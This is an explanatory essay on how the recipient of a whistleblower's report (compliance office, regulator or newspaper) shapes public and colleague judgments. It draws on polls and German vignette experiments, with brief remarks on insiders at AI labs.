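# How the route of a disclosure (internal, regulator or press) affects judgments of whistleblowers, and what this means for AI lab insiders

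## The three routes and what observers judge

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger for which an organisation where they work, or used to work, is responsible. They can report it to a manager or compliance office inside the organisation, to a public authority, or to journalists. Colleagues and strangers who hear of the report judge the whistleblower as well as the wrongdoing, and their judgment of the whistleblower depends partly on where that person reported it. Most of the evidence about these judgments comes from hospitals, insurers and government offices. People inside the companies that develop the most capable AI models now face the same question of where to report, and few public authorities are dedicated to AI.

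### One skipped test, three recipients

In an invented case, Joan works for a company that makes infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein. While filing paperwork, she finds a signed certificate for a test of the overdose alarm, but no data from the test. She asks around and learns that her team skipped the test to meet a shipping date.

Joan could report internally by going to the compliance office, which checks whether the company obeys the law and its own rules, or by speaking to a senior manager, calling a staff hotline or writing to the board. Very few people need to learn of an internal report. Under the University of Plymouth's whistleblowing policy, one senior officer keeps a confidential record of every concern, and the governors get a yearly report without the names of those involved. Only the company can then act on what Joan has found. Its managers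 can run the test, hold back the pumps and discipline whoever signed the certificate, or they can drop the matter. They decide how far the inquiry goes, whether to tell hospitals that already own the pumps, and what happens to Joan.

Suppose Joan instead writes to the authority that licenses medical devices. This is a regulator report, a disclosure to a public body with power over the matter. Officials now know about the test. Managers will know that somebody has talked when officials start asking for data, but the public may hear nothing for months, or ever. Depending on its legal powers, the authority can inspect the plant or order a recall. The company can no longer close the inquiry when it likes, but it still holds the records inspectors need, has its own engineers and lawyers draft the answers, and employs Joan.

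A press disclosure puts the skipped test in front of patients, hospital buyers, rival firms and Joan's colleagues at once. A newspaper cannot recall a pump, but its reporters can check the story and publish it, which can push people with that power to use it. Its editors can also decide that a missing test record is not worth the space. The company can still reply publicly and, if managers can work out who talked, it still has power over Joan. Whether they can work that out depends a good deal on the journalists. Ananian-Welsh (2021) points out in the *UNSW Law Journal* that the media's ability to receive information depends partly on whether they can keep a source confidential.

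The employer has the most to lose when a worker goes to the press. The law firm Linklaters, in *Blowing the whistle to the media*, says the fallout can be legal, reputational and financial, and adds that workers who go to the media often struggle to win legal protection. The disclosure can also harm people who had no say in it. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025), in *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, give the example of Claire, a hospital employee who tells a local newspaper about staff cuts that she fears are harming care. Patients may then go elsewhere, and some of Claire's colleagues may lose money or career prospects, which a report to the company's leadership would have spared them. Colleagues who judge Claire may therefore be people whose own jobs are less safe because of her disclosure.

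Whistleblowers often use more than one route. In *Organizational Dissidence*, Near and Miceli (1985) described people who complain internally, get no suitable response and then go public. Fischer and Gollwitzer call it a robust finding that the vast majority of whistleblowers speak up internally before they go public, so someone like Claire, who goes straight to the press, is the exception.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

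Whether Joan becomes a whistleblower by reporting to the compliance office depends on the definition. Under Near and Miceli's, which is still widely used, a whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them. That person could be a compliance officer, a regulator or a journalist. Near and Miceli knew that other writers reserved the word for people who went outside the organisation, but they included internal reports for two reasons. Any report shows that somebody has noticed the wrongdoing and means to stop it, which may itself be threatening. And researchers can find out whether internal and external reports turn out differently only if they study both.

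Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a much narrower definition, in which a whistleblower publicly accuses the organisation, is necessarily disloyal to it, and freely chooses to disclose to an outside party. The definition starts from a conflict of loyalties, framed in terms of confidentiality and an organisation's rights over its own information. Joan at the compliance office has disclosed nothing outside the organisation, so for Jubb she is not yet a whistleblower.

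The two definitions also differ on whether reporting counts when it is part of someone's job. Near and Miceli include an internal auditor whose job description requires reporting, whereas Jubb insists on a free choice. Neither definition makes motive part of the test, so Joan would still qualify if she acted out of spite towards the manager who signed the certificate. Observers, however, infer a motive for themselves.

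The choice of definition can greatly change a study's results. Suppose a hundred people at the pump company report something, eighty of them only to someone inside. Managers punish five of those eighty and ten of the twenty who went outside. A researcher who follows Near and Miceli counts all hundred as whistleblowers and finds that 15 per cent suffered retaliation, while one who follows Jubb counts only the twenty who went outside and finds that 50 per cent did.

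Studies also define their terms differently. Fischer and Gollwitzer told participants in their 2025 study that "external" recipients could be the media or the authorities, so the answers don't show which of the two a participant had in mind. *Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers' Moral Characters* (Brotzeller and colleagues, 2025) uses "external" only for the authorities and calls the newspaper route "public". Atkinson, Wesselmann and Lannin include public reporting in their definition of a whistleblower. A finding about "external whistleblowers" may therefore concern disclosures to regulators, to newspapers or to an unknown mixture of the two.

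### What observers judge

Once news of the skipped test spreads, a nurse who uses the pumps, a newspaper reader and the engineer at the next bench may all have opinions about Joan. Researchers measure several kinds of opinion, which are easy to confuse.

The simplest judgment is acceptability, meaning whether it was all right for Joan to go to the newspaper. Someone can answer no and still think Joan is a decent person who lost patience. Moral character is a judgment of her as a person. Brotzeller and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate a whistleblowing doctor in a short story on 16 statements, one of them that the doctor "is honest", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In the story, another doctor really has billed an insurer for services that nobody provided, so the participants never had to decide whether to believe the report. A high score shows that they thought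 well of the whistleblower, but it is only weak evidence that they would have believed the accusation if the hospital had denied it.

Credibility includes both belief in the claim and the impression that the person making it is competent and honest. The experiment in *Stakeholders' Attributions of Whistleblowers* (2022) measured impressions of the whistleblower, with separate ratings for goodwill, trustworthiness, competence and likeability. The participants were fraternity and sorority members and university alumni, and the stories varied the whistleblower's motive and whether the whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing. Both groups found innocent whistleblowers more credible and more likeable than complicit ones. The fraternity and sorority members also rated whistleblowers with altruistic motives more favorably. These ratings don't measure belief in the claim, and people sometimes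 reject what a trustworthy speaker tells them.

Near and Miceli's opening example shows how the judgments can diverge. A disgruntled employee tells the press that management refuses to fix flaws in a nuclear power plant. People might attribute the story to sour grapes, dismiss the flaws as technicalities, or want an investigation, and Near and Miceli wrote that each response had supporters among the American public. People who attribute the story to sour grapes have guessed at the employee's motive and used that guess to decide whether the claim is true, whereas people who dismiss the flaws as technicalities may believe the claim and doubt only that the flaws matter.

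Observers also decide whether to shun the whistleblower. In two experiments reported in *Peer Ostracism as a Sanction Against Wrongdoers and Whistleblowers* (Curtis, Robertson and colleagues, 2020), participants played a bystander at work who knows that one colleague stole and another reported it. In both experiments, participants were more willing to shun the whistleblower than the thief. The results were consistent with a sequence in which people judge the act, like or dislike the person accordingly, and then decide whether to keep their distance.

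Colleagues can be this cold to a whistleblower even when they believe her and think she behaved well. *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior* (Trevino and Victor, 1992) presents two scenario studies in which someone had reported a peer. Participants who saw that person as highly ethical also rated them as unlikable. Joan's neighbour at the next bench might be an example. He saw the empty test file weeks before she did and knows that the newspaper has the facts right. He also stands to lose his bonus if hospitals cancel their orders, and seeing her reminds him that he kept quiet. He stops having lunch with her, although he would have to confirm her account if an inspector asked him about it.

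For the patients it is the neighbour's belief that counts, since it may get the alarm tested. For Joan the lunches matter as well.

People with less at stake may judge whistleblowers more favourably. In experiments described by Kellogg Insight (2024), participants, including future human-resources professionals, rated an employee who turned in a friend for immoral behaviour as more moral and more hirable than one who did not. The researchers did not study what happens when the accused person or the organisation disputes the facts, which is when credibility would matter most.

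### What polls, experiments and field records can each show

A poll with a representative sample can estimate what share of a country's adults would accept a press disclosure. It is much less useful for explaining their judgments, because one respondent may be thinking of an unsafe pump and another of a leaked diplomatic cable, and changing the question's wording can change their answers.

In a vignette experiment, by contrast, everyone reads about the same pump. Researchers randomly assign groups to read versions of a short story that differ in one detail, such as who receives the report, so any reliable gap between the groups' ratings must come from that detail. But these stories give little context. Brotzeller and colleagues, whose German experiments varied whether the doctor reported the false billing and to whom, acknowledge that their stories left out much of what observers would know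 in real life, including whether the whistleblower had already tried to report internally.

What people say in a scenario study may also differ from what they would do. In *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) review methods for studying the decision to report and rate scenario studies as vulnerable to social desirability, the wish to look good to the researcher. They cite a laboratory experiment by Piero Bocchiaro and colleagues, in which an experimenter told students that a pilot study of sensory deprivation had caused panic and hallucinations, then asked them to recommend the study to fellow students as exciting. Students could report the experimenter by leaving a note for the ethics committee in a box on the wall. Of 149 students, 9.4 per cent did so. Of 138 participants given the same situation as a scenario, 64.5 per cent said they would report the experimenter.

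That gap concerns people's predictions about themselves, so the figure should not be applied to judgments of others. But people judging others are similarly tempted to give answers that make them look good. Someone who readily rates a fictional doctor as honest may still find it hard to sit beside a real one the week after the inspectors came. This probably distorts comparisons between routes less than absolute ratings, since every group in an experiment has the same wish to look good. Fischer and Gollwitzer consider scenarios a viable first step for finding out which factors are related, provided that researchers later check the results against actual behaviour. One such check is an economic game in which a player can report a cheating "manager" only by giving up real money. In the two games for which they list rates, about a third of players did so.

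Field records include complaint files, court cases and surveys of people who have seen wrongdoing at work. Their great advantage is that they cover real jobs and dismissals. The surveys still rely on people's memory and honesty, although falsely claiming to have reported something is a bigger step than overstating what one would do. In one such survey, at a large American military base, 26 per cent of the 1,224 employees who had observed wrongdoing told the management scholar Janet Near and colleagues that they had reported it.

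The weakness of field records is that the routes aren't randomly assigned. Suppose Joan goes to the newspaper after the compliance office has ignored her for six months, and the company fires her. The reason may be the article, the six months of quarrelling, or the seriousness of a defect that managers badly wanted to hide. People who take different routes tend to have different cases, so a table of outcomes by route mixes the effect of the route with the effect of the case. An experiment, in which nobody is actually fired, can separate the two effects.

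### Choosing a route and judging one

Most whistleblowing studies measure what people say they themselves would do. Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues (2021), in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, found 217 studies of the intention to report wrongdoing, with 289,458 participants in total, and in 117 of those studies the participants responded to a hypothetical case. Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, counted 174 articles on the stages up to and including the report and only 34 on the aftermath. Of those 34, 31 took only the whistleblower's point of view, two took the wrongdoer's, and one considered other people such as peers. Their search covered only journals on a ranked list for business schools, so it will have missed some psychology experiments, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain.

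Studies of where people would report wrongdoing are a poor guide to how they judge others who report it. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025) asked 724 people to imagine being a doctor in a dangerously overcrowded hospital and to decide whether and where to report it, so the answers concerned the participants' own conduct. Someone might choose the compliance office because they can't risk losing their income, or because they doubt a newspaper would be interested, and still admire a colleague who called a reporter. Another person might be willing to call a reporter but suspect anyone else who does so of wanting attention. A finding that most people would report internally therefore wouldn't show that they think less of those who go outside the organization.

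Some studies ask participants to judge whistleblowers as observers. In Decker and Calo (2007), *Observers' impressions of unethical persons and whistleblowers*, business students gave their impressions of an unethical executive and of the person who exposed the executive. They rated the whistleblower more favourably when the executive sought a small gain than when the executive sought a large gain or tried to avoid a loss. We would not expect this if people simply gave more credit for exposing bigger schemes. Such research has been slow to address the route of disclosure. In 2025 Brotzeller and colleagues knew of no published study of the motives that observers attribute to whistleblowers, so they developed their own questionnaire to test whether these attributed motives explain why the recipient of a disclosure matters.

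## What polls say about each route

In October 2012 the polling company ComRes asked 2,000 British adults when someone with inside information about serious wrongdoing should be free to publicise it through journalists, other media or the internet. ComRes ran the survey online for the University of Greenwich and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Ten per cent said as a first option in any situation, 34 per cent said whenever there are specific reasons, and 44 per cent said only as a last resort. Five per cent said never, and 8 per cent didn't know.

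The university added up the first three answers and reported that 88 per cent of Britons think whistleblowers should be able to use the media. The total is correct but combines very different views. Some of those people would let Joan ring a newspaper as soon as she found that her company had skipped the test of its pumps' overdose alarm. Others would make her wait until the compliance office, the board and the authority that licenses medical devices had all failed to deal with the problem.

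### Press first or press last

Suppose Joan goes straight to the press. The 10 per cent would allow it. The 34 per cent might, if they count an alarm that could fail on patients as a specific reason, but ComRes gave no examples of such reasons. The 49 per cent who answered "last resort" or "never" would not allow it. Support for going straight to the press is therefore between 10 and 44 per cent, at most half the 88 per cent who would let Joan go to the newspaper after everything else had failed.

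These answers concern whether a press disclosure is acceptable, not whether Joan is honest or right about the test.

ComRes also asked which way of stopping serious wrongdoing is most effective in British society. About half chose reporting to people in authority through official channels, 19 per cent chose journalists, and 7 per cent chose going straight to the public online. So 26 per cent thought some form of publicity works best, but only 10 per cent would allow it as a first option in any situation. At least 16 per cent of the sample therefore rated publicity most effective without choosing it as a first option.

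Newspoll had asked Australians the same questions in May 2012, and researchers at the University of Iceland later asked them in Iceland. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Submission to the South Australian Independent Commission against Corruption* (2014) includes the results for all three countries.

| Answer (per cent) | Britain | Australia | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the media as a first option | 10 | 7 | 9 |
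| Use the media when there are specific reasons | 34 | 34 | 27 |
| Use the media only as a last resort | 44 | 46 | 54 |
| Never use the media | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Official channels are most effective | 51 | 56 | 47 |
| Journalists are most effective | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Going online is most effective | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| There is no effective way | 12 | 9 | 18 |

The British and Australian answers are nearly the same. Icelanders had the least faith in official channels and were twice as likely as Australians to say that nothing works, yet they were the most likely to say that whistleblowers should go to the media only as a last resort. If people accepted press disclosures simply because they had given up on official channels, Icelanders should have been the least likely to say this. Three countries are too few for a strong test, but the pattern suggests that many people want a whistleblower to try official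 channels first even when they doubt they will work.

In both Britain and Australia, 81 per cent of people surveyed wanted society to support those who expose serious wrongdoing, even if they reveal inside information. Far fewer thought their compatriots agreed. In Britain, 47 per cent said that their society generally finds such disclosures acceptable, and HR Career's *Australia not an 'anti-dobbing' culture* reports that 53 per cent of the 1,211 Australians surveyed said the same of theirs. People may underestimate each other's tolerance, in which case Joan would face less hostility than she fears. Or they may find it easier to admit to a prejudice in their neighbours than in themselves, in which case the lower figures are the better guide to how people would treat her.

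In Britain, 71 per cent found it acceptable to reveal wrongdoing by the people in charge of an organisation, but only 58 per cent said so when the wrongdoer was a relative or friend who worked there.

Wim Vandekerckhove, who led the British research, concluded that if employers don't make it safer to speak up internally, people will support those who go to the media. Of the 1,114 respondents who belonged to an organisation, 75 per cent said they would feel personally obliged to report wrongdoing to someone inside it. Only 58 per cent were confident that something appropriate would be done, and 46 per cent thought management was serious about protecting people who report. These figures are consistent with his prediction but don't test it, because the survey didn't compare safe workplaces with unsafe ones.

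### What people say they would do themselves

*Attitudes to Whistleblowing* (2025), from the British whistleblowing charity Protect, uses a YouGov online survey of 2,121 adults in Great Britain from June 2025. Respondents chose from a list all the actions they would take if they witnessed wrongdoing or malpractice at work that affected others. Sixty-one per cent said they would tell their manager, 42 per cent would follow their employer's whistleblowing process, 22 per cent would tell friends, family or someone else, and 18 per cent would tell a union representative. Three per cent would go to the press, and 2 per cent would post about it on social media.

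Respondents could tick more than one box, so someone who planned to tell a manager first and a newspaper later could tick both. The share who would go straight to the press is therefore at most 3 per cent.

YouGov got very different answers when it asked whether people would ever go to the media or talk to a journalist about workplace issues they believe are of public interest.

| Answer by age (per cent) | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55+ |
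|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked "go to the press/media" on the list | 13 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Would talk to a journalist | 14 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Might, depending on the issue | 36 | 37 | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Would never do this | 33 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 44 |

Protect emphasised the age difference, with 14 per cent of the youngest group saying they would talk to a journalist, compared with 6 per cent of the oldest. But the survey included only 140 people aged 18 to 24, so the margin of error for that group is roughly six points either way. Young adults are probably more willing to say yes, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap also nearly disappears when people who said they might talk to a journalist are included. Half of the youngest group would or might do so, compared with 46 or 47 per cent of every other age group.

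Protect's explanation is that younger people have less to lose and are perhaps more naive. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the charity's own figures. Forty per cent of 18- to 24-year-olds said fear of damaging their career would stop them raising a concern, twice the share among people aged 55 and over, and they were slightly more likely to name fear of losing their job. Distrust of their employers doesn't explain why they would go outside their employer either, since 72 per cent thought their employer would deal with a concern very or fairly well, compared with 49 per cent of the oldest group. Inexperience is a better explanation. Only 27 per cent of the youngest group would follow their employer's whistleblowing process, compared with 47 per cent of the oldest, and some of them may not know that there is one.

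Ninety per cent of people aged 55 and over, and 61 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, said they would never post on social media about any work issue. Far fewer in each group ruled out talking to a journalist. ComRes combined journalists and the internet in its 2012 question about permission, so the 88 per cent figure may mask a similar difference between how many people would accept a newspaper story and how many would accept a post.

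### Why 88 per cent and 3 per cent can both be right

ComRes asked what other people should be able to do, while YouGov asked what respondents would do themselves. People can support a freedom they would never use, as many do with the right to strike. The difference between the headline figures therefore does not show that British opinion turned sharply against press disclosures between 2012 and 2025, or that one of the polls was wrong.

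People who call a journalist can lose their jobs, a risk they don't take by accepting that someone else may do so. In the YouGov survey, 44 per cent said fear of losing their job would prevent them from raising a concern at all, and 41 per cent named fear of reprisals. Protect also held two focus groups of five people each. Elspeth, 59, said nobody at her work speaks to the press under any circumstances, because "you're not going to jeopardise your job". Yousuf, 26, described regular training on not speaking to the press. Neither was giving an opinion of people who do talk to journalists.

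The two questions also bring different cases to mind. ComRes asked about wrongdoing serious enough to harm individuals, the organisation or wider society, and offered "last resort" as an answer. YouGov's "wrongdoing or malpractice in the workplace that affected others" could include a supervisor bullying new starters, and few people would call a newspaper about that before telling a manager. Half of the 88 per cent in the ComRes poll said the media should come last. If they saw the YouGov list, we would expect them to tick "manager" and leave "press" blank, which would be consistent with their ComRes answer.

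The best evidence that wording matters this much comes from within the 2025 survey. The figure was 3 per cent on the list of actions and close to half on the question with "ever" and "might", from the same sample over the same two days. Thirteen years and a change of polling company can't explain that difference.

The low YouGov figure is roughly in line with what whistleblowers have done. *Who blows the whistle to the media, and why* (Callahan and Dworkin, 1994) uses a 1980 survey of American federal employees in which 25 of 1,072 whistleblowers, or 2.3 per cent, had gone to the media. Davis Polk's *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct* describes a 2011 American survey in which 2 per cent of employees had started by reporting outside the company and never told their employer. Neither figure is exactly comparable with YouGov's, because the federal figure is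 a share of people who reported something, not of all employees, and "outside" in the 2011 survey could mean a regulator as well as a newspaper. Still, all three suggest that press disclosures are rare.

The few whistleblowers who went to the press often had the kind of case in which the public is more willing to excuse doing so. Among federal whistleblowers who had also told someone in their immediate work group, nearly 95 per cent of those who used the media said the problem had not been fully resolved or they didn't expect it to be, compared with about 81 per cent of the others. There were only 25 media whistleblowers, so that difference could easily be chance. In a second set of federal cases, the wrongdoing in those that reached the media was much more likely to involve more than $100,000 or to happen frequently. But the researcher had found the media cases partly by searching news stories,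 and newspapers are more likely to cover big cases.

### Polls that name no recipient

By the early 1990s, Callahan and Dworkin counted 37 American states that had passed whistleblower laws since 1981. None of those laws named the media as a proper recipient, fewer than a third protected a press disclosure at any point, and 24 explicitly excluded it. Callahan and Collins surveyed employees about legal protection in *Employee attitudes toward whistleblowing* (1992) and argued that employers should consider their views when deciding how to respond to whistleblowers. In the later British and Australian polls, only 5 per cent of people would have ruled out the media altogether. The countries and decades differ, but lawmakers seem to have been much more hostile to press disclosures than the public.

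More recent polls on legal protection find strong support but do not specify whom the whistleblower told. In a March 2026 survey of 1,502 Australians, the Australia Institute's *Polling* (2026) found that 87 per cent favoured stronger protections and 81 per cent thought whistleblowers make Australia a better place. In the United States, the National Whistleblower Center's *Marist Poll* (2020) reports that 81 per cent of likely voters wanted Congress to prioritise stronger laws for "employees who report corporate fraud". Respondents may have had different routes in mind, such as an accountant speaking to the audit committee or to a television crew.

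The Australian pollsters told respondents that a whistleblower is someone who reports potential wrongdoing "that isn't already being addressed". Respondents may well have pictured a person whose managers had done nothing, which is close to the last-resort case that most people accept. The 81 per cent figure is therefore not good evidence that people approve of someone going to a newspaper before managers have heard of the problem.

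Before asking about legal protection, the pollsters also told people that many whistleblowers suffer harassment, suspension or demotion. Such details may affect the answers. In 2021 the Australia Institute's introduction said that 80 per cent of whistleblowers suffer retaliation, and its question asked about "more" protections instead of "stronger" ones. Support was 73 per cent that year and 84 per cent in 2023, with the new wording. Over the same two years, the share who thought that whistleblowers make Australia better, a question with no reported change of wording, rose only from 75 to 76 per cent. Opinion on legal protection may have shifted, but the new wording probably accounts for some of the increase.

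### Where the regulator disappears

None of these polls separately measures what the public thinks of reporting to a regulator. The 51 per cent of Britons who chose "people in authority, via the official channels" may have been thinking of a compliance office, a government inspector or both. Blueprint for Free Speech relabelled this answer "internal channels" in its submission. That makes it look as though most Australians think reporting to the employer works best, when they said only that they preferred official channels to publicity.

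YouGov's list of actions gave respondents no way to say they would report to a regulator, although Protect counts this as whistleblowing. A separate question about ways of blowing the whistle to an employer included an "external reporting website", which between 17 and 28 per cent of each age group chose. But the examples given were Navex and Safecall, which run reporting services for employers, so this option still meant reporting internally, through a contractor.

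An Australia Institute poll found 84 per cent support for a whistleblower protection authority, which it described as a body that oversees and enforces whistleblower protection laws and gives whistleblowers guidance. People can support such a body without having a view on whether Joan should take her evidence to a regulator before raising it inside her company.

Many people might find even a well-worded question about regulators hard to answer. In a survey by the American law firm Outten & Golden (2026), 44 per cent of Americans were unaware of government whistleblower programmes. Some of them presumably know that regulators exist but not that employees can report wrongdoing to them.

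## Experiments that change only who receives the report

The polls don't show whether people would think better of Joan if she had taken the same evidence elsewhere. *Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers’ Moral Characters* (Brotzeller, Van Houwelingen and colleagues, 2025) reports three German studies that tested the effect of the recipient by changing only the ending of a story. In the largest, participants thought best of a doctor who reported false billing to the hospital's compliance department, and almost as well of one who reported it to the authorities. They thought much worse of a doctor who told a newspaper, and rated that doctor only slightly above one who kept quiet.

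### What people thought the whistleblower wanted

Observers have to infer a whistleblower's motive from what she did, and her choice of recipient is one of the few clues they have. If Joan goes to the compliance office, she seems to want her concern checked. If she calls a newspaper, she may want the same thing, but a colleague could also suspect her of wanting to embarrass the company or see her name in print. Brotzeller and colleagues thought these inferences might explain why some people call a whistleblower a hero and others call the same person a traitor.

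For their first study, meant to find out which motives come to mind, they recruited 201 people through university mailing lists, although only 13 per cent were students and the average age was 43. Participants read about an insurance company whose staff misled potential customers about its products. Another employee, called Stephan in some versions and Stephanie in others, learned of this. Depending on the version, the employee kept quiet or told the company's compliance department, the financial regulator BaFin, or a national daily newspaper. Participants then wrote in their own words why the employee had acted that way.

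Two coders who did not know the research question sorted the answers by motive and could assign more than one motive to each. Across all four versions, 52 per cent of answers mentioned a wish to help others, 36 per cent self-interest, 31 per cent a wish to do what is right, and 12 per cent a wish to harm somebody.

The researchers started with three of these categories, taken from earlier work on how people explain forgiveness and punishment. They added "doing what is right" because many answers fitted none of the three. Unlike helping, it means acting out of duty, whether or not anybody benefits. No participant attributed this motive to the employee who kept quiet. Participants most often attributed that employee's silence to self-interest.

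When participants had to think of the employee's motive themselves, they mentioned helping most often, then doing what is right, then self-interest, and harm least often. This order was the same for all three kinds of report, including the one to the newspaper.

### One doctor, four endings

In the other two studies, participants imagined being a hospital doctor. A doctor on their team, Dr Schmitt, had billed a health insurer for more services than patients received, and another colleague, Dr Bauer, found out. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned endings, in which Dr Bauer told nobody, told the hospital's compliance department, told the responsible authorities, or told a newspaper sold throughout Germany. Participants then rated Dr Bauer's motives and moral character from 1 to 6, so 3.5 is the midpoint.

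Study 2 had 125 participants and was partly a trial of the new questionnaire on motives. Study 3 had 742 participants, recruited through the online research panel PsyWeb. The researchers registered Study 3's hypotheses and design before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick an analysis afterwards because it supports the hypotheses. The table shows the average character ratings, with standard deviations (how much individual ratings vary around the average) in brackets.

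| What Dr Bauer did | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Told the compliance department | 4.34 (0.75) | 4.07 (0.66) |
| Told the authorities | 4.05 (0.92) | 3.87 (0.80) |
| Told a newspaper | 3.38 (1.12) | 2.83 (1.01) |
| Kept quiet | 2.70 (0.84) | 2.64 (0.85) |

In Study 3 the doctor lost 0.20 points by going to the authorities instead of the compliance department, and another 1.04 by going to the newspaper instead of the authorities. Whether such gaps are large depends on how much people's ratings differ anyway. The usual yardstick is the standardised difference, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical standard deviation of the two groups:

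d = (M₁ − M₂) / √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2)

If the groups were equally large, this gives about 0.27 for compliance department against authorities, and 1.14 for authorities against newspaper.

If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a 58 per cent chance that a random participant who read that Dr Bauer told the compliance department gave a higher rating than one who read that Dr Bauer told the authorities. That is not much above the 50 per cent expected if the route made no difference. On the same assumption, there is about a 79 per cent chance that a participant who read about the authorities gave a higher rating than one who read about the newspaper.

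Participants also disagreed most about the doctor who went to the newspaper. Their average rating was unfavourable (2.83, with a standard deviation of 1.01), but from these figures we would expect roughly a quarter of them to have rated this doctor above the midpoint.

The evidence that people prefer internal reports to regulator reports is weaker than it first appears. Brotzeller and colleagues found that the compliance department scored 0.72 points higher than the average of the two outside recipients, but most of that gap comes from the newspaper. The gap between the compliance department and the authorities alone was 0.20 points, with a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, assuming equal group sizes. That gap is probably real, but it could be tiny. In Study 2 it was 0.29 points, which could easily be chance because only about 31 people read each ending.

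It is also unclear how much better people think of a press whistleblower than of someone who does nothing. The gap was 0.68 points in Study 2 and 0.19 in Study 3, where it was borderline statistically significant. Study 2 was smaller and had a margin of error of about half a point, so the two results don't contradict each other, but Study 3 deserves more weight. Whistleblowers as a group did get better ratings than the silent doctor, but in Study 3 this was mainly because of those who told the compliance department or the authorities.

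### Which motives made the difference

For each of the four motives, participants in Study 3 rated three statements, such as "Dr Bauer wanted to help others". The published regression results imply roughly these averages, again assuming equal groups.

| Motive attributed to Dr Bauer | Kept quiet | Compliance | Authorities | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what is right | 2.4 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
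| Helping others | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Self-interest | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Harming others | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Participants attributed similar motives to a doctor who went to the authorities and one who went to the compliance department. They were much more suspicious of the motives of the doctor who went to the newspaper, and especially suspected a wish to do harm. In the first study, people rarely suggested this motive unprompted. Asking directly whether Dr Bauer wanted to harm others may have put the idea into some participants' heads, although the comparison is loose because the first study used a different story.

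The silent doctor got about the same score for helping as the one who told the authorities, which looks odd. A likely reason is that the statement doesn't say who the "others" are, so raters may have counted silence as helping Dr Schmitt.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much each motive contributed to the judgment of character. The analysis combines how much the ending changed ratings of a motive with how closely those ratings were associated with character ratings when the ending and the other three motives were held constant.

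Participants rated the motive of doing what is right about 1.36 points lower when Dr Bauer told the newspaper than when Dr Bauer told the authorities. Each additional point on that motive went with a character rating about 0.32 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.44, so this motive accounts for 0.44 of the 1.04-point difference in character ratings between the newspaper and the authorities. The suspicion that Dr Bauer wanted to do harm accounts for another 0.22 points, the weaker impression of wanting to help for 0.10, and self-interest for only 0.02. The remaining 0.26 points are a direct effect of the ending that none of the four motives explains.

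Participants suspected Dr Bauer of self-interest much more when the report went to a newspaper, but this suspicion counted for little because it overlapped with their views of Dr Bauer's other motives. Those who saw more self-interest did tend to give lower character ratings, with a correlation of −0.51 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). However, they also tended to doubt that Dr Bauer wanted to do the right thing and to suspect a wish to do harm. Among participants who agreed on these other motives, those who saw more self-interest gave almost the same character ratings as those who saw less.

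One explanation is that people can accept some self-interest in a person who is also doing the right thing. If Joan hopes to keep her professional licence by reporting the missing test, her colleagues may not hold that against her as long as they think she also cares about the test. Another is that the motives overlap too much for the analysis to separate them properly.

The mediation analysis also can't establish that the motives participants attributed to Dr Bauer caused their judgments of the doctor's character. The researchers randomly assigned the endings, so we can be confident that the ending changed both sets of ratings, but they did not assign the motives. Some participants may have disliked Dr Bauer for going to the newspaper and only then decided that the doctor must have wanted to harm somebody, which would produce the same correlations. The correlation of 0.78 between "wanted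 to do the right thing" and character may also come partly from people giving the same opinion twice, since that motive and "is honest" are both moral compliments and participants knew almost nothing else about Dr Bauer.

A better test, which Brotzeller and colleagues propose, would tell participants what kind of person the whistleblower is, for instance caring or selfish, and also vary the recipient. The American experiment in *Stakeholders’ Attributions of Whistleblowers* varied the whistleblower's motive but not the recipient. Fraternity and sorority members rated altruistic whistleblowers more favorably. Because the researchers assigned the motive, this is good evidence that motives can cause such judgments, including a selfish motive, which contributed almost nothing in the German analysis. But the researchers reported this effect only for that group and not for the university alumni.

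### Would people judge Joan the same way?

Everyone in Studies 2 and 3 imagined working on the same team as Dr Schmitt, so a newspaper story about false billing would embarrass their own hospital, and perhaps themselves. The results are therefore a better guide to how the engineers at Joan's company would judge her than to how a patient or a newspaper reader would. Brotzeller and colleagues cite an experiment by Maria Giuseppina Pacilli and colleagues in which people judged a whistleblower from their own group more harshly. If that holds here, outsiders would probably judge someone who goes to the press less harshly than these participants did. But the participants only imagined being colleagues, and had no salary or friendships at stake.

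The type of wrongdoing matters too. Dr Schmitt's billing was plainly dishonest, the insurer lost money, and there were authorities responsible for handling it. A newspaper story would probably do little for patients. Joan's pumps might fail to sound an alarm during an overdose, and a newspaper could warn hospitals within a day. Participants who rated a press disclosure as less helpful than a regulator report in the billing case might well rate it as more helpful in Joan's. An AI lab insider may be warning about something dangerous but legal, so that there are no "responsible authorities" to tell.

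The wording of the endings may also have made the newspaper look worse. Participants read that the compliance department was "responsible for ensuring that the hospital complies with all legal requirements", and that the authorities were responsible too, but they learned only that the newspaper was sold all over Germany. We don't know how participants would have judged a doctor who went to a health reporter known for checking stories carefully, or to a small medical journal.

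The story mentions no earlier internal report, so participants may have assumed that the doctor who called the newspaper had skipped the compliance department. If so, the experiment measured how people judge someone who goes straight to the press, and it is a poor guide to how they judge someone who turns to journalists as a last resort.

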